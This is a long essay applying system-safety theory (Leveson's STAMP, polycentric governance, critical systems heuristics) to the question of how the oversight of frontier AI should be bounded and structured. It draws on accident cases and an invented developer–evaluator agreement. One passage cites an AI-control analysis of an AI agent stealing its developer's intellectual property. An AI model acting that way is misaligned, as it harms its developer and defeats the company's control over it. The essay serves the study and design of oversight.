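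The inspection report of 1998 is the best evidence for the wide view. The report showed that *E. coli* was appearing increasingly often in treated water. The local health inspector filed it, assuming that the environment ministry would deal with the problems. The commissioners accepted Stan Koebel's promise to fix them. The mayor and the municipality assumed that the utility would deal with them, and the ministry had too few inspectors to return. Each body could point to another that seemed to be dealing with the problem, so a separate analysis by any of them might well have treated it as another body's responsibility. An analyst would have had to look at all four to see that nobody was acting.

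Walkerton also shows that a complete diagram might achieve little. Leveson drew hers afterwards, using an inquiry's findings. In January 2000, environment ministry staff had already told the provincial government that nothing now ensured that the ministry and the medical officer would hear about contaminated water. The staff had found the missing feedback without any special method, but the government, which had removed it and was the only body with the power to restore it, ignored them.

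### Where two controllers meet

Leveson expects accidents in places where two controllers' work overlaps or meets. She takes the idea from the researcher Jacques Leplat, who cited a steel industry study in which 67% of technical incidents with material damage happened in areas of shared activity, although those areas were only a small part of the total. Leplat also described an iron and steel plant where a signal showed transport workers the state of the blast furnace. The signal broke and stayed broken because the furnace and transport departments were each waiting for the other to repair it.

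In another of her cases, a rocket put the military satellite Milstar into the wrong orbit because an engineer had mistyped a number in the flight data. Several groups tested the software, but none tested it with the actual flight data because each believed another group was doing so. The nearest manager with authority over all of them was far above them in the hierarchy. She cites a suggestion that the risk grows with the number of management levels between two groups and their nearest common manager.

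The Überlingen collision happened where the work of two controllers, the onboard system TCAS and air traffic control on the ground, overlapped. Leveson compares their safety requirements. Both must give advice that keeps aircraft apart. Ground control must also keep aircraft out of dangerous weather and restricted airspace, which TCAS cannot do, and TCAS must depart as little as possible from ground control's instructions. When their advice conflicted over Überlingen, one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the ground controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both crews had followed the same source.

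Someone analyzing only TCAS or only ground control could have concluded that its advice was sound. The danger came from mixing the two, which an analyst can see only by studying both along with the pilots who have to choose between them. Overseers of AI could put a developer in a similar position. After an incident, one regulator might order the company to shut a model down at once, while another might want it kept running under observation to find out which customers it had affected. Either order might be reasonable, but a company that partly obeyed both might do worse than if it followed one.

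### Who could assign the duties

Settling a conflict like this in advance requires someone with authority over both controllers. Leveson says that whoever designs a social control structure must assign each safety requirement to some part of the structure, along with the authority to carry out the requirement and accountability for the result.

Walkerton shows how responsibility, authority and accountability can be separated. When the town built the well in 1978, representatives of the environment ministry suggested controlling the use of the land around it. This gave the town council a responsibility it had no authority to carry out, because the province had never given municipalities that legal power. Officials later warned that budget cuts could expose the environment ministry to lawsuits. The province then passed a law that barred people from suing the government if the minister's failure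 to apply environmental rules had harmed them, which made the minister much less accountable for using an authority he still had.

In American aviation, Congress and the FAA can assign all three. Congress makes the law, the FAA certifies aircraft under it, and manufacturers know what they have to show and to whom. Air traffic rules settle conflicts between airlines' interests. Above the national level, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, sets standards that member states apply through their own laws, though a state can opt out of a standard by giving notice. This is simpler still inside a single organisation. After the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia*, NASA took some safety decisions away from its programme managers and gave them to an independent technical authority under its chief engineer. When it later wanted that authority to answer to the directors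 of its centres instead, NASA could simply move it.

A national legislature could do the same for the frontier AI companies, agencies and evaluators within its jurisdiction. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects them to evaluate and reduce systemic risks, as Carlucci and colleagues note. But neither California nor the Union can assign duties to the other's authorities. If they made conflicting demands about the same model, no higher level would decide which prevailed.

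An international body like aviation's could assign oversight duties, but only if governments agreed to be bound by it, including those that see each other as rivals in AI. Developers could instead divide duties among themselves through an industry association, which would fit Leveson's view that regulation is not essential. But the association could not assign duties to a regulator, and a company that disliked its own duties could leave. Civil society groups are the hardest to fit in, because their usefulness as critics depends partly on nobody telling them what to do. A diagram can include them, as Leveson's includes unions and user associations, but the other bodies cannot count on them to perform a particular check.

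So the wide view lacks the assigner it needs, unless oversight can work without one. The political economist Elinor Ostrom argued that some communities can govern shared resources that way.

### The control structures published so far

Researchers have applied Leveson's ideas to AI for several years. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) used decades of work on automation in dangerous industries to draw seven lessons for preventing harm from AI. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what the AI field could learn from past disasters, credits STAMP with bringing regulation and management into the engineering analysis, but lists as an open question whether STAMP will also be useful for AI.

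The published structure closest to the wide view concerns a Dutch city's welfare office. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, including Dobbe, 2026) studies Avola, a tool that applies written welfare rules and advises caseworkers on whether an applicant qualifies. The researchers began with the city's public register of algorithms and filled in the rest through interviews, documents and workshops with city staff, ombudsmen and civil society organisations.

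The resulting structure runs from the applicant up to the national parliament. Caseworkers use Avola to help decide on applications, and the city's product owner manages the contractor that built it. The product owner and the staff who run the register report to the aldermen, who approve or reject such systems before the city uses them. The aldermen report to the city council, and above the council de Troya and colleagues put the Ministry of the Interior, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Putting all this in one structure also shows that the aldermen commissioned both Avola and the register through which the public is supposed to scrutinise it.

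What De Troya and colleagues left out matters as much as their choice of top level. They were mainly interested in the register, so they did not consult Avola's developers. Their eight participants included no caseworkers or welfare applicants. They treat the European Union's AI Act as a channel for complaints and a source of future duties, not as a level above the Dutch parliament. Avola also differs greatly from a frontier model. It applies rules that people wrote, one city uses it, and one country's law governs nearly everyone involved.

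Work on frontier AI has mostly drawn the system boundary around the company. The talk *STPA & AI Control* does this, and the loss it studies is the theft of the company's intellectual property by an AI agent working inside it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) gives outsiders a small role by treating requests from external scrutineers as control actions on the company, but this does not by itself establish who must make the requests or what happens if nobody does. The analyses by Carlucci and colleagues and Barrett and colleagues also mostly leave regulators out of the control structure. None of these works sets out a control structure for frontier AI oversight as a whole, though other published work may attempt it.

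### Authority that exists only on paper

If someone drew such a structure with a legislature at the top, a sceptic could object that it shows an authority nobody holds. A national parliament can make laws for a company in its own capital but may have little power over a company on another continent, and the diagram would show both relationships with the same kind of arrow.

Even the Dutch example has a trace of this problem. The Senate votes on bills that the House has passed but does not instruct the House, so that part of the chain shows the path of a bill more than who controls whom. The mistake does little harm there because Dutch law still determines who decides what. It could do much more harm in frontier AI, where a developer that saw a legislature and a regulator above it in the diagram might assume that they were handling a hazard when neither had the power to. Walkerton's officials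 made much the same assumption about one another, even though most of them had a real government above them.

Leveson's diagrams offer a partial answer. She warns that the duties in her drug safety diagram are those assumed in its design, and that the bodies may not be fulfilling them. For Walkerton she made two diagrams, one of the control structure in theory and one of the structure at the time of the accident, with dotted lines for channels that still existed but no longer worked. An analyst of AI oversight could likewise draw legal powers, voluntary promises and mere hopes in different ways. The resulting diagram would probably have several bodies at the top with no line joining them, which would be less elegant than a pyramid but more accurate.

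A better defense of the wide view is that a diagram can expose a duty nobody holds, even if nobody can assign it. This has already worked on a smaller scale. Carlucci and colleagues found that four control actions inside a developer had no public owner. In the Dutch workshops, civil society staff asked which body held Avola's contractor to account, and the register did not contain the answer. De Troya and colleagues also found that the city kept no figures on Avola's errors and might be handling complaints one at a time, in which case nobody would notice a pattern or ask the contractor to correct it.

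When one model covers the whole of society's oversight, the same search extends to the links between organisations. An analyst could ask who tells an evaluator that a developer has changed a model since the evaluator tested it, or who warns other countries when one regulator discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. A company that analyses only itself has no reason to ask the second question and may not think to ask the first.

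How much publishing the gap achieves depends on whether anyone could fill it. If a legislature or a company could, publication puts pressure on them, though they can ignore it, as happened at Walkerton. If nobody could, the diagram is still useful to the bodies below the gap. A developer that had been counting on a regulator to catch a certain hazard would see from the diagram that no regulator is there to do so, and under Leveson's worst-case assumption it would have to deal with the hazard itself.

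## The view that oversight has many centres and no top

Scholars of polycentric governance think oversight can work without anyone to assign duties, though the wide reading of Leveson's rule requires someone to do so. In their view, independent bodies can keep a shared problem under control by watching, bargaining with and competing against each other. An analyst who accepts this would draw the system boundary around the problem the bodies share rather than around what any one of them can design.

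### Independent centres that form a system

Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren brought the idea into the study of American cities in 1961. Reformers complained that metropolitan areas had too many overlapping governments, including cities, counties and special districts, and wanted to merge them into one, which Ostrom and his co-authors called Gargantua. The three replied that nobody should judge the existing arrangement before studying how it worked. They granted that a single large government suited harbours, airports and mass transit, but expected it to be slow and clumsy with local needs such as changing the traffic signals at one junction.

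They used "polycentric" for many centres of decision-making that are formally independent of each other. Researchers have to find out case by case whether the centres also form a system. The centres form one to the extent that they take account of one another when they compete, make contracts and cooperate, or turn to some mechanism for settling conflicts, so that they behave consistently and predictably towards each other.

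The centres in a polycentric system take account of one another, while those in a fragmented one do not. Two regulators who test the same AI model without knowing about each other are fragmented. They begin to form a polycentric system if they share results, divide the tests between them, or have an agreed way to settle which of two conflicting orders a developer should follow. A polycentric system also differs from a decentralised one. A government that delegates powers to its regions can usually take them back, whereas the centres in a polycentric system hold their powers in their own right.

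Oversight with no top can still have common rules. Aligica and Tarko, in *Polycentricity*, define the term as many decision centres with limited and autonomous powers, operating under an overarching set of rules. In southern California, for example, cities that pumped water from the same underground basins took their disputes to the state courts. The courts decided the cases, and the cities had to obey the rulings, but the courts did not design or run the water system and mostly left the cities to manage it afterwards.

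No court has that standing over frontier AI worldwide, so the overlapping bodies within one country may meet the full definition more easily than the worldwide arrangement does.

### Police departments and irrigation canals

Elinor Ostrom, who worked with Vincent Ostrom, tested the reformers' claims on the police. Indianapolis had recently merged its government with that of the surrounding county, but some towns in the county had kept their own services. She and Gordon Whitaker compared three of these towns with three city neighbourhoods of similar size and population, and surveyed residents about their experience of the police. According to the *Reason* article *Centralized Policing Is the Wrong Solution*, the small forces did better than the city's on most measures and about as well on the rest.

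Ostrom and Whitaker, in *Community Control and Governmental Responsiveness*, also studied police in Black neighbourhoods, whose residents were often among the least satisfied with their local force. Ostrom's group worked in Chicago and St Louis too, and other researchers repeated the design in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Ostrom later reported that they had found no case in which a large, centralised department outperformed smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods.

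A further study of 80 metropolitan areas found that two or more police departments rarely provided the same service to the same residents, so there was little of the overlap that worried reformers. With the same resources, the most efficient departments in areas with many forces also produced more than the most efficient ones in areas with few. However, areas did better when only a few bodies provided radio communication and crime laboratories. Some AI oversight work, such as running expensive tests that need rare expertise, might similarly suit a few shared bodies even if other work does not.

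The other large body of evidence comes from irrigation. Researchers in Ostrom's group coded published case studies of 47 irrigation systems. Of the 25 that farmers managed, 72% performed well, compared with about 40% of the 12 that governments managed. Case studies written for other purposes are a weak sample, so the group also collected its own data in Nepal. Wai Fung Lam compared systems there on their physical condition, the water that reached farmers at the far end of the canal, and the size of the harvest. After he allowed for differences in terrain and other conditions, the farmers' systems did better on all three. The finding held when the database grew to 229 systems.

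These results show that a single authority is not always necessary, and that replacing several bodies with one can make a service worse. They are less informative about rare disasters. Residents meet their police and farmers see the water in their canal, so both can tell fairly soon whether the arrangement is working. People who depend on the oversight of frontier AI might not find out until something has gone badly wrong.

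### Drawing the boundary around the shared problem

Under the 1961 article's own rule for boundaries, the criterion of control, a government's boundaries should include the events it needs to control. Pasadena, a city near Los Angeles, had severe smog but covered too little of the area where the smog formed to do much about it. The counties set up air pollution districts, and when these also proved too small, the state of California took on more of the work.

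Leveson's rule starts from the designer, whereas Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren start from the events that need controlling and ask which body, or combination of bodies, could cover them. Under Leveson's rule, Pasadena's engineers could treat smog from elsewhere as part of the system's environment, but under the criterion of control, the mismatch between the city's boundaries and the area the smog covers is itself the problem.

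If no single body is large enough, several can work on the problem together. Elinor Ostrom studied water users on the Californian coast, including private water companies, city utilities and oil companies, who were pumping groundwater faster than it refilled and so letting seawater seep in. They met every month in a private association, went to court against each other, and campaigned to persuade the legislature and the voters to create a special district to replenish the water. The system was the underground basin and everyone who drew on it, although nobody had designed it as a whole.

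Ostrom called each of these settings an action situation, in which people in certain positions choose among the actions open to them and jointly produce an outcome. To describe one, a researcher lists the participants, their positions, the actions each position allows, what the participants know, how much control each has over the outcome, the possible outcomes, and the costs and benefits of each. Formal games have the same parts, so researchers can model simple cases mathematically.

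Rules from outside shape each situation, and the outcome of one situation can change the rules of another. For instance, the vote to create a replenishment district produces a body that can make its own decisions. Influence can also be circular, since the water users whom the district charges are among those who campaigned for it.

A groundwater basin has a physical edge that helps an analyst decide who belongs in the system, but frontier AI does not. The shared problem might be one model, one dangerous ability that many models have, or competition between companies, and each choice brings in different participants. Defining the system by a shared problem removes the need to find a designer, but the analyst still has to choose the problem.

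### One evaluation agreement, drawn twice

An invented case shows how the two ways of drawing a system's boundary differ. A developer agrees to let an outside evaluator test whether a new model can carry out cyberattacks. The developer will read the evaluator's report before deciding whether to release the model.

In a STAMP diagram, the developer's release committee is the controller and the model's release is the controlled process. The evaluator supplies feedback, much as a temperature sensor does for a reactor. It would become a second controller if the agreement let it block the release. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, such as the committee approving the release before the report arrives, or approving a version that engineers changed after the tests. In one loss scenario, the evaluator got access too late to try the hardest attacks, and the committee assumed that the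 model lacked any ability the evaluator had not found. The analyst can turn each of these into a constraint, such as a ban on releasing a version that differs in any important way from the one the evaluator tested.

The diagram captures timing, versions and mistaken beliefs well, but it shows the evaluator mainly as a source of information. The evaluator is also an organisation that wants to be invited back. An analyst using STAMP can list commercial pressure as one reason for poor feedback, but the four steps of STPA do not lead directly to the terms of the agreement that create it.

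Ostrom's approach starts with those terms. She sorted the rules that shape a decision situation into seven kinds, each affecting one of its parts.

| Kind of rule | What it settles | A possible term of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who may take up or leave a position | The developer chooses the evaluator and can end the agreement at any time |
| Position | Which positions exist and how many people hold each | There is one evaluator, and a release committee of five |
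| Choice | What the holder of a position must, may or must not do | The evaluator may test for cyberattacks but for nothing else |
| Information | Who must, may or must not tell whom what | The developer need not mention changes it makes after testing starts |
| Scope | Which outcomes the participants can affect | The report can lead to new safeguards but cannot delay the release |
| Aggregation | How separate decisions combine into one | The committee decides by majority, and the evaluator has no vote |
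| Payoff | Who bears the costs and who gets the benefits | The developer pays the evaluator |

"Boundary" has a narrower meaning here than in Leveson's work, because it concerns who can take part and not where the system ends.

The testing is one of several linked situations. The two organisations first negotiate the agreement, and either can walk away. The evaluator then runs its tests under the agreed terms, the committee decides on the release, the two sides settle what the evaluator may publish, and months later they negotiate over the next model. An evaluator that expects to want access again may soften the wording of its report. That pressure comes from the later negotiation, which lies outside the STAMP loop around one release.

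Ostrom's method has a weakness of its own, because it does not identify states that must never occur. Both organisations could be satisfied with their agreement, and every rule could be clear, yet the model could still be released with a dangerous ability that neither had looked for. The method also has no equivalent of the four ways a control action can be unsafe, so an analyst could describe all seven kinds of rule without asking whether the tests came too late.

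The drawings work best together. STPA yields the requirement that the released version match the tested one. The list of rules shows that the agreement does not oblige the developer to report changes. The chain of situations shows that the evaluator's chance to insist on a reporting term is during the negotiation, when it can still refuse to sign.

### What safety researchers dispute in STAMP

Studying accidents has led some safety researchers to favour polycentric control. David Woods of Ohio State University helped found resilience engineering, which studies how organisations cope with events they did not plan for. He argues that every team, machine or agency can handle only a limited range of situations, and that events will sooner or later go beyond it. A unit close to its limit needs neighbours that notice and help, as when hospitals accept ambulances diverted from a full emergency department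 nearby. Woods wants initiative to move between units as conditions change, because a designer cannot decide in advance who should lead in a situation nobody foresaw.

Woods and Matthieu Branlat have described how such networks break down. Units may use up their spare capacity faster than they can restore it, or keep to a plan after conditions have changed. They may also work against each other even when each acts sensibly, as when fire crews on opposite sides of a building drive the flames towards one another.

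The unsigned blog post *Polycentric Control* describes a nuclear power plant as nested layers, with the industry's regulators, investors and trainers outside, the plant's managers within, and the operators at the centre. The outer layers set how much freedom the inner ones have, and take longer to make sense of events. The post argues that organisations do better if they give more discretion to the people closest to the work when conditions change quickly. It says more control from above works well in stable fields such as commercial aviation and nuclear power, because it draws on long experience.

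Frontier AI changes quickly, so on this principle the people closest to the models should have more discretion. But those people work for the developers, whose judgement oversight is supposed to check. The principle is better suited to operators who share their managers' aims than to companies under commercial pressure. The nested layers are also close to Leveson's hierarchy, so a writer who calls oversight "polycentric" does not always disagree deeply with her.

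Lintern and Kugler (2017), in *Management by Hierarchical Control versus Mindfulness*, give the fullest criticism of hierarchical control among these works, but they would keep a hierarchy rather than have many centres. They want to add what the organisational theorists Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call mindfulness, a constant alertness to small signs of trouble. They say that Leveson's approach assumes a thorough analysis can find the hazards in advance, whereas mindfulness assumes that no analysis can anticipate everything. They would have an organisation hold firmly to a few core values and give people considerable freedom in how to achieve them.

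Lintern and Kugler also object that rules can remove one danger and create another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, airlines fitted cockpit doors with strong locks to keep hijackers out. In 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight used the lock to keep the captain out and crashed the aircraft. The lock did create a new danger, but Lintern and Kugler go too far when they say that such a crash would have been impossible under the earlier arrangements. American investigators attributed the loss of an EgyptAir flight in 1999 to a co-pilot's actions at the controls, even though the captain had got back into the cockpit.

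Leveson's defenders can reasonably reply that an analyst using STPA should ask how locking the door could be dangerous, and should then find the case where the person locked out is the captain. A safety constraint such as "people who would harm the flight must not control it" also leaves open which procedure should achieve it.

STAMP does not require a single controller either, as Leveson's analysis of Überlingen showed. Her idea of control also includes social influences such as insurance. An analyst could therefore draw Woods's network of units as a control structure with many links between bodies at the same level.

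Two disagreements remain after these replies. Leveson wants someone above two controllers to settle their conflicts in advance, while the Ostroms would also accept bargaining or a court ruling once a dispute arises. In STAMP, the analyst fixes who is responsible for what, whereas Woods expects responsibility to move in ways nobody can list beforehand. A control structure can include rules for handing over responsibility, but only for handovers someone anticipated.

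Lintern and Kugler's most practical criticism is that finding a hazard does not protect anyone if managers then ignore it. They accept that Leveson's analysis, done competently, would almost certainly have found the management failures behind the *Deepwater Horizon* oil rig disaster of 2010. Having several centres of oversight might help, since a body that the managers do not control can keep raising the hazard, but it would still need some way to make them act on it.

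### One institution for AI or several

The debate about AI has mostly concerned international institutions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for lessons in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements. They define centralisation as the degree to which one global institution coordinates, oversees or regulates a set of AI issues. Trade is fairly centralised under the World Trade Organization, while hundreds of separate treaties cover the environment.

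Their evidence for centralising includes a damaging conflict between two environmental goals. From 1987 the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-damaging chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be potent greenhouse gases. No body had the authority to reconcile the ozone rules with climate policy, and governments took decades to amend the protocol. Taking part in separate institutions also costs more. A small country or a civil society group may be unable to send people to every meeting, and each institution has to hire its own machine learning experts, who are scarce.

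However, central institutions take a long time to build. Cihon and colleagues report that 19 countries took 8 months in 1947 to agree to cut tariffs by 26%, while 125 countries took 91 months, in talks that began in 1986, to agree to a 38% cut. A single institution also gives lobbyists a single target, and its failure could discredit later attempts. Strict commitments may keep powerful states out, but relaxing them to bring those states in may leave the institution with little effect.

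Cihon and colleagues conclude that design matters more than the degree of centralisation, and that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation. They expect fragmentation to last for now, and recommend monitoring how far different bodies' rules contradict each other, whether the bodies are taking steps to complement each other, and whether they are filling gaps without being told to. These questions are close to the 1961 test of whether independent centres form a system.

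Three years later, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023), in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, described global AI governance to date as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution or hierarchy. They cite a Council of Europe inventory of 154 AI governance initiatives by national authorities and 166 by international organisations between 2015 and 2021. These counts do not show whether the bodies were taking account of one another.

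*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) presents polycentric governance as a goal as well as a description. It argues that lawmakers go wrong by treating AI as a familiar kind of thing, such as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure. Each comparison brings its own body of law, and the result is a patchwork with no shared account of who is responsible for what. The paper proposes treating some advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and businesses, and setting up a federal, polycentric arrangement in which the four check each other's power.

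Their diagnosis shows that supporters of polycentric governance can object to fragmentation as strongly as supporters of central control do. The proposal has two difficulties as a model for frontier AI. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues say it presupposes liberal democracies with market economies, so it leaves open how it would deal with China. It is also unclear whether an AI system can be a separate centre. They claim only that some AI systems now exercise power as institutions do, not that they are persons. But a developer can retrain its model or switch it off, so the model lacks the formal independence that the 1961 definition requires, even if it makes many decisions without anyone's approval.

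### Relying on each other and choosing the weakest

Critics of polycentric oversight worry mainly that each body may relax because it assumes another is checking, and that companies may choose whichever body is least demanding.

In reply to the first worry, defenders can cite Cihon and colleagues, who note that all the parts of a decentralised arrangement would have to fail at once for it to fail in the way a single institution can. The strength of this argument depends on how independent the parts are. Suppose three bodies examine a model and each has a one in ten chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. But if each makes less effort because the others are also looking, and its chance of missing the ability rises to one in two, all three will miss it one time in eight, which is more often than one careful body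 working alone would.

This happened at Walkerton, where several bodies left the same inspection report for others to act on. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren described a related danger in 1961. A city that enforces pollution rules while its neighbours do not puts its own firms at a disadvantage, so each city excuses its failure to act by pointing to the others. The police studies found that departments rarely duplicated each other's work. That answers the complaint about waste, but it also means that there was seldom a second department to catch what the first had missed.

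Evidence also supports the worry about choosing the weakest body. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries resisted a United Nations trade body's attempts to deal with intellectual property, pushing the issue first to a specialist agency and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. They also note that leading AI firms sent representatives to an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but seemed to give UN meetings less priority. Tallberg and colleagues warn that states with less regulation could gain an advantage in developing some AI applications, which might set off a race to the bottom.

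A choice of forums can also lead to stricter rules. Campaigners against landmines left a deadlocked UN forum and obtained a ban through a separate treaty, signed in Ottawa in 1997, although several major military powers never joined it. In AI, an evaluator or regulator blocked in one forum could take its findings to another. Companies may also follow the strictest market's rules everywhere if that is cheaper than making a different product for each market, but this gives them no reason to obey rules that apply only to models they never sell.

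Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren recommended competition between public bodies only where the effects of a service stay within the provider's area. People who suffer from their town's poor street cleaning can complain, vote or move. If a country approves a dangerous model, people elsewhere may suffer too, but they have none of these remedies there. On the Ostroms' own terms, then, frontier AI is a poor candidate for open competition between regulators, who need some means of settling conflicts and enforcing agreements.

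Laboratory experiments suggest that the parties can sometimes create those means themselves. Elinor Ostrom, Roy Gardner and James Walker gave groups of eight players tokens to divide between a safe investment and a shared resource that became less profitable as the group put more into it. A group would have earned most by putting 36 tokens into the shared resource. Standard theory predicted 64, and players who could not communicate put in even more. When players could talk face to face between rounds, they made agreements, mostly kept them, and earned much more, although nobody enforced the promises. Groups that chose to set up their own system of fines earned 90% of the best possible return.

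The players could see after each round whether the group had overused the resource. Developers cannot always see whether a rival has skipped a test, and an agreement to slow AI development would face the same difficulty. So the experiments support giving the parties a place to negotiate, but also suggest that agreements will be fragile unless somebody can check that the parties are keeping them.

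Who does the checking matters too. Ostrom found that in shared fisheries, forests and canals that lasted, the people who monitored use were users themselves or answered to them, and penalties began low and rose with repeated offences. Michael Cox and two colleagues later examined over 100 studies that tested her list of such features, and about two-thirds supported it. When a developer chooses and pays its evaluator, the evaluator answers to the developer instead. A legislature could change this for companies in its territory by funding evaluators itself, or by giving them a right to publish that no contract can take away.

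## The view that those affected should help to draw the boundary

C. West Churchman, a philosopher and management scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used control to separate a system from its environment decades before Leveson did. In *The Systems Approach* (1968), he wrote that managers deciding whether something belongs to their system should ask whether they can do anything about it and whether it matters to their objectives. If it matters but they can do nothing about it, it is part of the environment. For example, a department whose budget comes from head office should normally treat the budget as part of the environment. If the department can influence the budget, some of the budgeting process belongs inside the system.

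Leveson's rule would give much the same answers, but Churchman also asked about the managers themselves. In 1971 he listed nine conditions for something to count as a system, which include having an environment and a decision maker, according to Open University teaching material. He later asked who the decision makers are and who they ought to be. If the wrong people are in charge, a boundary around what they control may be accurate but still be a poor basis for redesigning the system.

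### Twelve questions, each asked twice

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss student of Churchman's who became a policy analyst, developed these questions into critical systems heuristics, a method of twelve questions about the assumptions behind a plan or system. Ulrich and Reynolds (2020), in *Critical Systems Heuristics*, group them by where a system gets its motivation, control, knowledge and legitimacy. The table gives simplified versions.

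| Source of influence | People | What concerns them | Where conflicts arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who benefits? | What is the purpose? | What counts as success? |
| Control | Who decides? | Which conditions for success do the deciders control? | Which conditions are outside their control? |
| Knowledge | Who provides expertise? | Which knowledge and skills matter? | What assures people that the plan will work? |
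| Legitimacy | Who speaks for people who are harmed but not involved? | What chance do those people have to express their own interests? | What room is there to reconcile different views of the world? |

People answer each question twice, for how things are and for how they ought to be. Ulrich and Reynolds suggest that groups start with how things ought to be, because strangers find it easier to begin with their hopes and because everyone then knows which values lie behind the later descriptions of how things are.

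Ulrich and Leveson agree that a system is an abstraction, so nobody can find its boundary by inspecting the world. Leveson therefore recommends the boundary that is most useful to designers. Ulrich is more concerned with who gains and loses from the choice. Any boundary makes some facts relevant and excludes others, and acting on it serves some people better than others.

Ulrich, in *A Brief Introduction to Critical Systems Heuristics (CSH)*, says that no method can identify the right boundary. CSH can help people see what each boundary leaves out, but he thinks the choice of which one to act on is a question of legitimacy that democratic institutions should settle. On this view, the people who will live with the consequences should have a say in drawing the boundary, even if they know nothing about engineering.

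### The release of a model

The control questions apply to the hypothetical developer in the evaluation agreement described earlier. As things are, a committee of five decides whether to release a model after an outside evaluator has tested whether it can carry out cyberattacks. Suppose the committee also controls the release date, the safeguards, the choice of evaluator and the threshold at which the model's abilities count as too dangerous. It does not control the law, rival developers, the people who will try to misuse the model, or how well the victims have protected their computers.

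Leveson's rule would draw the boundary there. But the manager of a hospital that might suffer an attack could object if asked how things ought to be. She might want a regulator to be able to stop the release. She might accept the committee's control over the safeguards, because nobody else knows the model as well, but want someone else to set the threshold.

A version of Ulrich's checklist in naturalsciences.ch's *Emancipatory boundary critique* describes the decision maker as whoever can change the measure of success. If the committee can raise the threshold after seeing the test results, it can approve almost any model without breaking its own rules.

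The developer could reply that a regulator might set the threshold badly and take years to correct it, or that a committee unable to adjust it might have to withhold a harmless model because of a faulty test. Both points are reasonable, and Ulrich's questions do not settle the dispute. But if the hospital manager and the developer write down both sets of answers, they can see that they disagree about who should hold a particular power. Otherwise they might argue only about how dangerous the model is.

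### An evaluator the developer can dismiss

Leveson's rule does not require anyone to consider what ought to lie outside the designer's control. A developer that hires an evaluator and can dismiss it has some control over it, so the evaluator falls inside the boundary. This is useful for designing the tests, because the developer can give the evaluator more time or make sure it receives the right version of the model. But the evaluator is there to check the developer's judgement, and it may hesitate to criticise a company that can dismiss it.

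Ulrich and Reynolds argue that some of the things that affect a system should stay outside it, so that the people concerned do not depend entirely on whoever controls it. A system may be set up with good intentions and later become corrupt or harmful, and something outside it must then be able to stop it. They give expertise as an example of something that decision makers should not control alone.

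Reynolds applied this idea when he evaluated three projects in Botswana that were meant to involve rural people in planning. In his ideal arrangement, the people who shared the land would make the decisions, but he still listed expertise "not beholden to decision maker" among the things they should not control. The case for an independent evaluator therefore does not depend on a low opinion of companies.

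Leveson could reply that an analyst using STAMP would notice that a checker was too dependent and recommend a remedy, such as NASA's independent technical authority. But NASA could later change whom that authority answered to. Similarly, a developer that chooses to make an evaluator independent can reverse that choice.

If the evaluator were outside the developer's control, the developer could no longer count on the evaluator's tests under Leveson's worst-case assumption. But outsiders would have more reason to trust the evaluator's report if the developer could not influence it.

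An evaluator that the developer cannot dismiss may still achieve little if the developer decides what it can see. Dutch municipal ombudsmen, who mediate between citizens and the city, are protected on both points. De Troya and colleagues explain that the city council appoints them and receives their reports, and that the municipality must cooperate with their investigations. A legislature could give evaluators of frontier AI a similar position within its own territory.

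### Groups left at the margin

Even when people have a chance to say how things ought to be, others may not take their answers seriously. Midgley's *Systemic Intervention* (2000) examines how some groups come to be in this position. When one party draws a narrow boundary around an issue and another draws a wider one, Midgley calls the people and concerns between the two boundaries marginal. Some people may treat a marginal group as "sacred", or deserving special respect, while others treat it as "profane", or something they can disregard.

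If the view of the group as profane prevails, routines can entrench its low standing. Midgley's example is unemployed people in Britain, who have to "sign on" to claim benefits, which many people see as a ritual humiliation.

In Carlucci and colleagues' analysis of a frontier developer, members of the public are marginal in this sense. They are outside the company's boundary but inside any boundary drawn around society, and the list of losses does not include injury to them. Nothing suggests that the researchers think little of the public, but if a company used such a list for years, its staff might come to see injured outsiders mainly as a threat to the company's reputation.

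Midgley also doubts that agreement shows a boundary is fair. Ulrich wants boundaries that the citizens concerned could accept, but a fairly diverse group may agree on one because the people who would object are absent. A developer, a regulator and an evaluator might agree that a release decision is about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and think they had been thorough, even though nobody about to lose a job to the model was there to disagree. Midgley proposes bringing in people from beyond the agreed boundary, and he counts anyone who can throw new light on the insiders' understanding as a stakeholder.

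Midgley's account is better at identifying marginal groups than at explaining why they stay marginal. Charlton objected that it lacks a social mechanism, and Midgley accepts there is a case for adding one. He also acknowledges that when people successfully challenge marginalisation in one place, the change rarely spreads.

### Mapping a welfare tool with outsiders

The study of Avola, the Dutch welfare tool, provides some evidence of what outsiders can add to an STPA. The eight participants were four municipal staff, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, and one adviser each from two civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. Three of the municipal staff worked on algorithm governance, and the fourth was Avola's product owner.

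De Troya and colleagues first interviewed the municipal staff. They then drew a preliminary map of Avola and its oversight, mainly from the city's public register of algorithms. Next they held a workshop where the four outsiders discussed what they expected from the register. For the mapping, the researchers printed the preliminary map on a large sheet of paper for participants to correct.

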